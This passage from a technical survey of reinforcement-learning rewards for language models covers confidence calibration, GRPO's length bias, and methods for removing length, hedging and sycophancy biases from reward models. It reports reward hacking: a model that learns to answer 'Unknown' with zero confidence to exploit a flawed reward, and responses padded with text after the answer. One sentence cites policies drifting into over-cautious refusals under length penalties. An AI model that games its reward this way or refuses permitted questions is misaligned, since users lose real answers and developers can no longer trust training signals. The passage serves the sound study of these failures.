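RLCR's accuracy was 0.9 points lower than the first row's and 3.9 points lower than the second's. Compared with the first row, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five tests and less accurate only on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Accuracy on the 2024 problems was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. On a set of recent programming problems, RLCR reached 26.7%, GRPO 32.0% and DCPO 31.4%. The last row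 of the table is the best evidence for separate training, because only that part of the method differs.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out exactly when a single reward serves both goals. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. The best policy is both honest and as accurate as possible if

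- f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal and negative at every confidence level, which makes honest confidence the best choice;
- f is at least as large as g as q approaches zero, so that a model with almost no confidence gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

RLCR meets both conditions. Both ratios equal −2, and at zero confidence a right and a wrong answer each earn 0. Doubling the weight on the squared gap breaks the second condition, because a right answer with zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. Under this reward, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence averages −0.12, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

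Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from an added constant, every reward of this kind is an average of the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues over many thresholds. For RLCR, the weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t). A model that states 60% confidence is scored as if it had answered at every threshold below 60% and abstained at every threshold above.

In their experiments, Qwen2.5-3B learned to exploit the flawed rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

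| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double weight on the squared gap | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus a logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double weight, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. Some answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but had no visible effect on another, so models do not always learn to exploit the loophole.

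The two papers are compatible. Tan and colleagues describe the policy that earns the most reward, while Ma and colleagues describe the direction of individual training steps. Even when the highest-reward policy is the right one, training can approach it slowly or fail to reach it within a few hundred steps.

The proof of the conflict also applies poorly to RLCR, because it treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its average confidence, whereas RLCR compares each answer's confidence with that answer's outcome. In the example with 90% and 70%, the squared-gap penalty is 0.01 for right answers and 0.49 for wrong ones, so it favours right answers.

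A different weakness could explain the losses on hard problems. Under RLCR, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one with the same stated confidence q. At 10% confidence the difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward, so training gives the model less reward for solving problems on which its confidence is low. Tan and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. They tested another reward that meets their conditions but gives a right answer only about 0.1 more at 10% confidence, and it cut accuracy on easy questions from a mathematics dataset from 53.1% to 33.1%. The effect should be weaker in Ma and colleagues' experiments, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores part of the difference. Neither team tested this explanation.

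DCPO has a theoretical flaw. Its confidence reward uses the absolute gap between stated confidence and a target, which, as Tan and colleagues note, is not a proper scoring rule. If 60% of answers are right and the model cannot tell which, the equal-weight targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The model then maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.8 for every answer. The measured calibration was still good, perhaps because the model could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

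### How GRPO's loss favours long wrong answers

In many reasoning runs, answers grow longer during training, and developers have often taken this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues trace part of the growth to how GRPO averages its loss. It averages first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers in the group, so each token's share of the reward or penalty shrinks as the answer gets longer.

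If a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer to the same question are both wrong, and each receives a penalty of 1 relative to the group, the penalty per token is 1/100 = 0.01 for the short answer and 1/400 = 0.0025 for the long one. Training pushes the short answer's tokens down four times as hard, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. For right answers the effect is reversed, because short ones get more reinforcement per token.

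Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), does not divide by length. Every token in both wrong answers then gets the same penalty, so the long answer's total penalty is four times the short one's. The method also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. In their runs, wrong answers stopped getting longer, and reasoning performance did not drop.

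Like GRPO, every popular open-source implementation of PPO that the team examined divided by answer length, although the formula for PPO does not. Some of the growth in answer length in earlier RLHF experiments may therefore come from the code. The code cannot explain all of it, since Singhal and colleagues found no growth when they trained with PPO on a reward for harmlessness.

The practical effect of the averaging is less clear. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the pressures from right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, and the bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of the whole answer. By the same reasoning, a model that gets most questions right should drift toward shorter answers, and one that gets most wrong toward longer ones. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained only on correct answers wrote shorter outputs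 than one trained on both correct and incorrect answers, which supports the link between wrong answers and longer outputs.

The only direct measurement is small. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model late in GRPO training with an earlier version on 100 school mathematics problems. The later model's wrong answers averaged 295 tokens, up from 281, while its right answers stayed at an average of 212.

The starting model also matters. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO was unstable on a small base model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. That model's wrong answers were also much longer than its right ones. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning and whose answers varied less in length. GRPO's division by length has little effect when answers are about equally long.

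Answers in *Ring-Zero* kept growing under equal token weights, which complicates the case for this correction. With equal weights, long wrong answers no longer get a smaller penalty per token, but long right answers get more total reinforcement than short ones. If the hardest problems need long solutions, this can strengthen the model's tendency to write at length. The model then also writes longer answers to easy questions, where the extra length doesn't help. When every sampled answer to an easy question is right, all of them earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no signal to lengthen or shorten them.

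### Useful reasoning and padding

Longer reasoning often helps. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues, who report the example, point out that language models process text in chunks of several letters, so spelling out a word gives the model information it would otherwise lack.

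Damani and colleagues tested the effect of including a passage in RLCR's responses on how the answer might be wrong. With the passage, responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03. Without it, they averaged 113 tokens and ECE was 0.09. Accuracy was about 62% in both cases, so the passage made the stated confidence more reliable without making the answers more accurate.

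Phrases that look like careful thought are weak evidence that an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3's base model already wrote remarks such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from that base model with reinforcement learning, wrote them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

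Some growth in length is unrelated to reasoning. During the training of *Ring-Zero*, one version of the formatting rule allowed text after the final answer, and responses quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. The developers stopped this by requiring the response to end right after the answer.

Penalising each token limits length directly, but it can remove useful reasoning as well as padding. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens subtract 0.05. On a hard problem, 2,000 tokens of checking that raise the chance of success from 50% to 70% add 0.2 to the expected reward and subtract 0.1, so the model should keep them. On an easy problem that the model already solves 99% of the time, the same checking adds at most 0.01, so the model should drop it. If the penalty is 0.15 per thousand tokens, the checking subtracts 0.3 and lowers the expected reward even on the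 hard problem. At either penalty, when extra reasoning raises the chance of success by only a percentage point or two, the best response is a short guess, unless the reward also penalises errors.

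## Removing a bias from the reward

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether an explanation is too long. Developers therefore still use reward models for open-ended answers and try to remove the bias from the scores. They can change the comparisons that the reward model learns from, the way it trains, or the scores it gives after training. Singhal and colleagues' length penalties and balanced data were early attempts, and Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C make similar corrections for the bias toward stated confidence.

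Longer answers are often better, and a preference label does not show how much of the preference is due to the extra content and how much to the length itself. Every correction for length bias therefore relies on some assumption about this split, and it scores answers wrongly when the assumption is false for them.

### Rewriting answers to separate length from content

To break the link between length and content, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers so that only one of the two changed. They sorted answers into five length classes and took 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was in a longer class. They then made two kinds of rewrite:

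- Same content, different length. The rewrite adds or removes filler, repetition and roundabout phrasing until the answer is about as long as its rival.
- Same length, different content. The rewrite drops details or swaps in other information, which makes the answer worse.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. The researchers replace A with A′, which has the same content but is as short as B. If the reward model now prefers B, they conclude that it had preferred A for its length. They count a pair as biased if more than half of such comparisons reverse the original preference, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion.

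For each biased pair, the reward model then trains on two new comparisons. In one, B is preferred to A′, and in the other, A is preferred to a version of A with the same length but worse content. The full set has about 412,000 comparisons.

The label that B beats A′ comes from a reward model, not a person. The method assumes that the model's preference between answers of equal length reflects their content. If the model judges content poorly, many of the labels will be wrong. Shortening A may also have removed something useful.

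The results suggest that this is a real problem. The table compares reward models built on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model. ODIN is an earlier correction that changes the reward model's design. Random choice would score 50% on all three measures.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter answer | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, chat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 71.8% |
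| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| Retrained on the new comparisons | 49.3% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Retrained, but only a small set of added weights | 24.8% | 49.7% | 73.2% |

The original reward model usually got the first kind of pair wrong because it scored the longer answer higher. Full retraining removed this tendency but left the model's accuracy at about chance. On RewardBench, the original model was better than chance only on chat, and it lost that advantage after retraining, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise general performance.

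Policies trained with PPO did much better on AlpacaEval when they used the retrained reward model. In this benchmark, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, here Llama 2 7B Chat. The length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long, rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 37.2% with the retrained one. The ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, although the answers were 45% shorter.

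Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain, because the policy trained with ODIN wrote slightly shorter answers still and its ordinary win rate was only 11.3%. The comparisons between intact and damaged answers may have taught the reward model to reject kinds of bad text that RewardBench does not contain, but the experiment did not test this.

### Marking the biased answer as worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simpler kind of artificial pair. They started with human-labelled pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o then added the feature to the losing answer, and they trained the reward model to prefer the original winner to this altered loser. The labels are fairly reliable, since adding jargon to a losing answer will rarely make it the better one. The team also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots'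 answers.

The drop in average disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5%, was very uneven across features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure (lists) | +4.7 |

Almost all the improvement was in the biases toward vagueness and jargon. The correction made results worse for lists and flattery. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

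In every artificial pair, only the losing answer has the feature, so the number of these pairs determines how much they lower the reward model's score for it. Suppose lists win 655 of 1,000 ordinary pairs in which only one answer has a list, the rate in the reward models' training data. Adding 310 artificial pairs in which the list loses brings its win rate to 655 out of 1,310, or 50%. A reward model that used only this feature would then score lists and prose equally. With 1,000 artificial pairs, the win rate would be 33%, and the same model would score lists 0.72 points lower than prose.

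Neither number of pairs is right in general, because the right number depends on how often people prefer a list when two answers are otherwise the same. Ordinary labels do not isolate this preference, so developers would need human judgments of controlled pairs, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected for their tests.

### Two outputs, one of them discarded

Other methods change the reward model rather than the comparisons. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has two outputs instead of one. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, one output is meant to capture length and the other quality, and training uses the correlation with length to separate them. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

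In the Everest example, the padded answer scored 1.5 and the short one 1.0. Suppose the padded answer got 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for length, while the short answer's score was all for quality. Added together, the two outputs still predict that 62% of people would pick the padded answer, so they fit the labels. But a policy that receives only the quality score loses 0.1 points by padding.

ODIN separates length from the rest of the reward using the Pearson correlation, which measures only linear relations, so the score can still depend on length in other ways. For example, if answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 1, 0 and 1, the correlation between score and length is zero, but a policy that writes 200 tokens can gain a full point by adding another 100.

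*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang et al., 2025) introduced causal reward modelling, which aims for a stricter condition, that an answer's score would stay the same if only its length changed. The method divides answers into groups by length and adds a penalty to the training loss when the reward model's internal representations are distributed differently across the groups. This also catches nonlinear dependence on length. However, if longer answers are more complete on average, quality itself depends on length, and a reward fully independent of length cannot measure it accurately.

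### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve in their method, FiMi-RM. It has three stages:

1. An ordinary reward model trains on preference pairs and acquires its usual length bias.
2. A very small second network, which receives only the length of an answer, learns to predict the reward as well as it can.
3. The reward model trains further on the Bradley–Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, where r̂ is the small network's prediction and ρ is the Pearson correlation.

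The first part of the loss trains the reward model to match the labels, and the second penalizes scores that can be predicted from length alone. During the last stage, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can learn any new relation between length and the scores.

The table shows results for reward models built on Gemma2-9B. The first three columns give accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For the last two, the reward model chose the best of eight answers, and GPT-4 compared its choice with an answer from the fine-tuned starting model.

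| Correction | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter | All pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 62.9% | 179 |
| Fixed penalty on length | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 158 |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 168 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% | 123 |

Overall accuracy shows almost none of the difference between the methods. FiMi-RM's accuracy fell by almost 12 points on pairs where the longer answer wins and rose by almost 19 on pairs where the shorter answer wins. Because the longer answer wins in 58% of pairs, the two changes nearly cancel in overall accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%.

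ODIN did reasonably well here, although it did badly in Kim and colleagues' PPO experiment. Both teams tested it against their own method, and Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a much weaker base model.

Nearly equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair shows that the reward model no longer uses length as a shortcut, but not that it should have no preference for length. Zhao and colleagues concede this, noting that people often rate thorough explanations higher and sometimes explicitly ask for long answers.

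### Subtracting a curve from finished scores

A developer who has only a finished reward model can correct its scores without any training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus from a batch of scored answers and subtract it:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − f(length of y).

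The method estimates f at a given length by fitting a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths, giving the most weight to those closest in length. Repeating this at every length produces a smooth curve. A few hundred answers are enough to estimate the curve, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

The subtraction gives the true reward only if three assumptions hold. The data must contain enough answers at every length, and the bonus must change gradually with length. Most importantly, the average quality of answers must be the same at every length. If longer answers are better, f includes their extra quality, and subtracting f removes that too.

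Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models using RewardBench. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character, used alone, reduced it only to 0.21. Reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can be too weak for one model and too strong for another. The correction and the fixed penalty together raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 percentage points, and the worst result was a loss of about one percentage point.

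The correction also improved trained policies. Two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each wrote five answers to about 60,000 instructions. A reward model picked the best and worst answer to each instruction, and the chat models were then trained on these pairs with DPO. Using corrected scores to pick the answers raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and about 7 for Gemma. It also reduced how much DPO lowered scores on eight standard benchmarks.

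### Why a correction across prompts can fail within them

Training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt, but the curve is fitted to answers from all prompts. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length among answers to the same prompt, but are higher on prompts that call for long answers, by one point for every 100 words. Over many prompts, the fitted curve then rises by about one point per 100 words. Subtracting it creates a bias against length, because an answer 50 words longer than another answer to the same prompt loses about half a point more.

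Fein and colleagues found errors of this kind when they applied the fitted curve to five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, this within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a weak preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

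On school mathematics, the correction instead favored longer answers. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the within-prompt correlation between length and reward rose from +0.03 to +0.15, and the accuracy of its best-of-64 choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. This is probably because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the fitted curve of reward against length slopes downward, and subtracting it raises the scores of longer answers relative to shorter ones.

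These results are consistent with the gains that Huang and colleagues measured. They trained policies with reward models from 2024 that had a strong length bias, and removing a large bias can help even if the correction introduces a small error. Most of the models that Fein and colleagues tested already had almost no length bias between answers to the same prompt. FiMi-RM calculates its correlation over batches that mix prompts, so it could have the same problem.

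### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues propose correcting the reward model's internal activations instead. Just before its last step, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, the vector h. The last step usually multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is w · h plus a constant, where w is the vector of weights. If padding shifts h in roughly the same direction for every answer, removing that direction from h should remove the padding's effect on the reward.

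To find the direction, the researchers collect vectors for padded and concise versions of the same correct solutions, subtract the mean of the concise ones from the mean of the padded ones, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result p. The correction is

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends along p. With α = 1, the formula completely removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the part at right angles to p unchanged. This is called null-space projection.

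In this invented example, each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. The reward weights are w = (1, 0.5), with no constant, and the direction of padding is p = (0.6, 0.8).

| Answer | h | Reward before | p · h | h′ | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Correct, padded | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.5 | 3.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Wrong | (1, 1.5) | 1.75 | 1.8 | (−0.08, 0.06) | −0.05 |

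Before the correction, padding added one point to the score. Afterwards, the two correct answers score the same and still beat the wrong one. But the concise answer's lead over the wrong one shrinks from 0.75 to 0.55, because the correction also removed some information about correctness that lay along p.

The same procedure works for hedges, with p taken from hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The figures for hedges are averages over four benchmarks.

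| Reward model | Padded right solution beats a wrong one: before, after | Hedged right answer beats a direct wrong one: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 84%, 47% | 40%, 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 68%, 76% | 28%, 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71%, 81% | 53%, 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56%, 76% | 52%, 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68%, 70% | 46%, 72% |

The projection corrected both DeBERTa's bias toward padding and the newer models' bias against it, because it removes the direction whether it raised or lowered the reward. For the newer models, accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedge correction.

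Removing the general bias against hedges also revealed a sensible pattern in Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, which favored the direct version of a right answer more often when the model could identify that answer as right. Before the projection, the model scored the direct version of a right MMLU answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it had ranked the options correctly. After the projection, it did so 65% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly and 34% when it had not.

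Removing a whole direction can also do harm. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels, the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. With partial removal (α = 0.5), the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. Removing a model's preference for high confidence discards information if that preference already depends on correctness.

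### Results when choosing the best of 64 answers

The tests with padded and hedged answers use artificial pairs. Fein and colleagues also used each corrected reward model to pick from 64 ordinary answers. They found new directions for this test. For general instructions, they did so by comparing the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts.

On general instructions, the correction reduced the average strength of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. An automatic judge, controlling for length, compared the answers each reward model chose with and without the correction. The corrected choices won 54% of the time for DeBERTa and about 52% for the three Skywork models, but only 46% for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

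On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because of DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. The newer models had almost no length bias among ordinary solutions, so there was little to correct. The projection therefore seems most useful as protection against deliberate padding, which a policy might learn during training, though the researchers did not train one to test this.

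### Why the projection failed on sycophancy

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added to each question a line in which the user suggests an answer. They then removed the direction that separates agreeing with the suggestion from disagreeing. If the correction works, the reward model should stop following wrong suggestions but still learn from right ones. The table gives simple averages over the four benchmarks.

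| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion on questions it had right: before, after | Accepts a right suggestion on questions it had wrong: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67%, 64% | 44%, 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46%, 35% | 47%, 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26%, 18% | 44%, 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52%, 50% | 82%, 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29%, 24% | 39%, 27% |

In every model, useful agreement fell more than harmful agreement. The tradeoff was very poor for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which even followed wrong suggestions more often than before on school mathematics (89%, up from 76%).

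Reward models represent agreement with a correct suggestion much like agreement with a wrong one. When Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from the activations, its AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. For padded and concise solutions it was between 0.84 and 1.00, and removing a single direction brought most models close to chance. Agreement is harmful when the user is wrong, and a fixed direction for agreement doesn't encode whether the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement with false beliefs needs the same information as an input.

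### Choosing the correction for each dataset

All the methods so far require the developer to name the bias in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) prepares corrections for several features and selects among them automatically. The features include length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji.

The method has three steps:

1. A small network learns a detector for each feature from the reward model's activations. It trains on natural differences between answers, such as their word counts, and on rewrites that add or remove the feature.
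2. For each feature, the method finds the direction C in which the activations vary along with the detector, and changes the reward weights to w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C. It picks the strength λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount.
3. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the original scores vary with each one and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the top correction or combines several.

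With λ = 1 and C parallel to p, the formula has the same effect as the projection. In the two-number example, the new weights are (1, 0.5) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3), which again give both correct answers a reward of 0.5.

The last step needs only answers and their scores, not preference labels. In 89% of trials, it made the same selection with 100 examples as with the full dataset. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models on tests designed to expose bias. RRM, the stronger of two rival methods, retrains the reward model on additional pairs.

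| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one correction | BiasReducer, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, raised the average only to chance. As with Kim and colleagues' retrained models, the correction mostly stopped the reward models from being systematically wrong. Results also varied widely, from 40% for one corrected model to 70% for another.

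Choosing a correction for each dataset helped in some cases. On JudgeBiasBench, the correction chosen for that dataset gained 6.0 points, while the single correction that had done best on the held-out pairs gained 1.0. On RM-Bench-Hard, the single correction did slightly better, gaining 6.6 points against 6.2.

The team then trained two small policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the policies' answers for quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, and for unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy.

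| Policy and reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Corrected reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Corrected reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is the most direct evidence that editing a finished reward model can prevent padding in a trained policy. For Qwen3-4B, the correction removed 46 of the 57 words that training had added, and quality rose. Both runs used the same reward model, Mistral-7B, which had gained the most from the correction on two of the three tests, so other reward models may benefit less.

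Sycophancy also fell, although the projection had failed on it. The two results come from different measures. The judge rated how sycophantic the answers were, but Liu and colleagues did not report whether the policy had also become less willing to accept a user's correct suggestion.

### When a request needs a long answer

BiasReducer ranks features by how much the scores depend on them, regardless of whether that dependence is justified. On a dataset of requests for detailed reports, accurate scores should depend on length, and the method could remove that dependence. This would be overcorrection, the removal of a justified preference along with the bias.

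Suppose a reward model scores each answer at its true quality plus 0.002 points per token. Across the dataset, true quality also rises by an average of 0.002 points per token, because longer answers tend to contain more. A curve fitted to the scores against length therefore rises by 0.004 points per token. A user asks how to treat a burn and gets two answers, one of which leaves out when to see a doctor.

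| Answer | Tokens | True quality | Original score | Bias removed (0.002 per token) | Fitted curve removed (0.004 per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 200 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Complete | 500 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Removing only the bias leaves the complete answer half a point ahead. Removing the fitted curve puts the incomplete answer first, and a policy trained on those scores would learn to leave out the advice about the doctor. The overall correlation between score and length would not reveal this problem, because it would be near zero, as intended.

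This kind of harm has appeared in practice. In the experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, removing length from the reward more than doubled failures on prompts where the preferred answer was longer. Fein and colleagues attribute newer reward models' bias against padded solutions to curation against verbosity.

One remedy is to adapt the correction to the prompt. Bu and colleagues took this approach in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), after observing that existing methods often overcorrect. According to Zhao and colleagues, Bu's method adds a component that analyses the prompt and uses the result to reweight the reward. Such a component could halve the correction in the burn example, which would restore the right order, and apply the full correction to the prompt about the boiling point of water on Everest.

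The prompt often doesn't show how long the answer should be. "Explain photosynthesis" could come from a child or a biology student, and an answer that suits one would be padded or incomplete for the other. If a component learns the right length from preference labels, it can also learn the annotators' bias, since they may have favoured padded answers to such prompts. Human judgments of controlled pairs, collected separately for different kinds of request, would be better training data, though Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that even a majority vote of three judgments per pair may be somewhat noisy.

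## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Length, hedging and agreement with the user are correlated in ordinary answers, so a correction aimed at one of them can change the others. Lamparth and colleagues describe a harmful case called reward bias substitution. Developers remove one bias from the reward, but training then changes another feature unrelated to quality, and the answers do not improve or even get worse.

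### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for this, the team extended the GRPO experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained against Skywork-Llama-8B, did not become more overconfident. The new runs subtract a length penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ = 8, a response loses 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. The team trained the model with λ set to 0 (the control), 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

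They then tested the models on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which the models answered in their own words, and 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions. The models also stated the probability that each of their trivia answers was right.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of answers to general prompts | 204 tokens | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (TriviaQA) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
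| Accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ECE (TriviaQA) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC (TriviaQA) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy (MMLU) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU scores showed no problem. But on the trivia questions, the model trained with λ = 8 was wrong more often, stated higher confidence, and was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The control runs didn't show these changes, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user questioned it, showed no clear trend.

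Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from a fall in accuracy. The size of that fall is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four seeds gave quite different results.

The strength of the penalty matters too. Before training, the model's answers averaged 192 tokens, so ordinary training had added only 12. The runs with λ = 4 roughly undid that growth, and their changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, which made answers about 11% shorter than before training. Because there was little length bias to remove, the experiment is better evidence about pushing a model to be brief than about removing that bias.

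The experiment also does not establish why accuracy fell. The model may have started refusing questions, but the team did not measure refusals. Lamparth and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the grader compared each answer with the known correct answer, but such a grader would mark a refusal as wrong. They also cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025), in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty drifted into over-cautious refusals.

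The proposed explanation for the rise in confidence is that the penalty discourages hedging, which uses tokens and already gets lower scores from reward models. The team did not count hedges or check whether the reward model scored the more confident answers higher. The result also comes from only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### How the pressure moves

An invented example shows how a length correction could remove hedges. Suppose the reference policy's answers average 200 tokens and three hedges, with a variance of 2,500 for length, a variance of 1 for the number of hedges, and a covariance of 20. The correlation is then 0.4, so longer answers tend to contain more hedges. This is plausible because models sometimes add qualifications and elaboration when they are unsure.

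The reward has two biases. It adds 0.002 points per token and subtracts 0.04 points per hedge. If both features are normally distributed, optimal training changes the average of each by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β = 0.05, the changes are

length: (0.002 × 2,500 − 0.04 × 20) / 0.05 = +84 tokens

hedges: (0.002 × 20 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.

The number of hedges stays the same because two effects of the reward cancel out. Hedging directly lowers an answer's reward, but longer answers get higher rewards and contain more hedges. A developer who sees that answers are padded but contain as many hedges as before might well correct only for length.

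| Reward per token | Change in length | Change in hedges |
|---|---|---|
| +0.002 (original) | +84 tokens | 0 |
| 0 (length bias removed) | −16 tokens | −0.8 |
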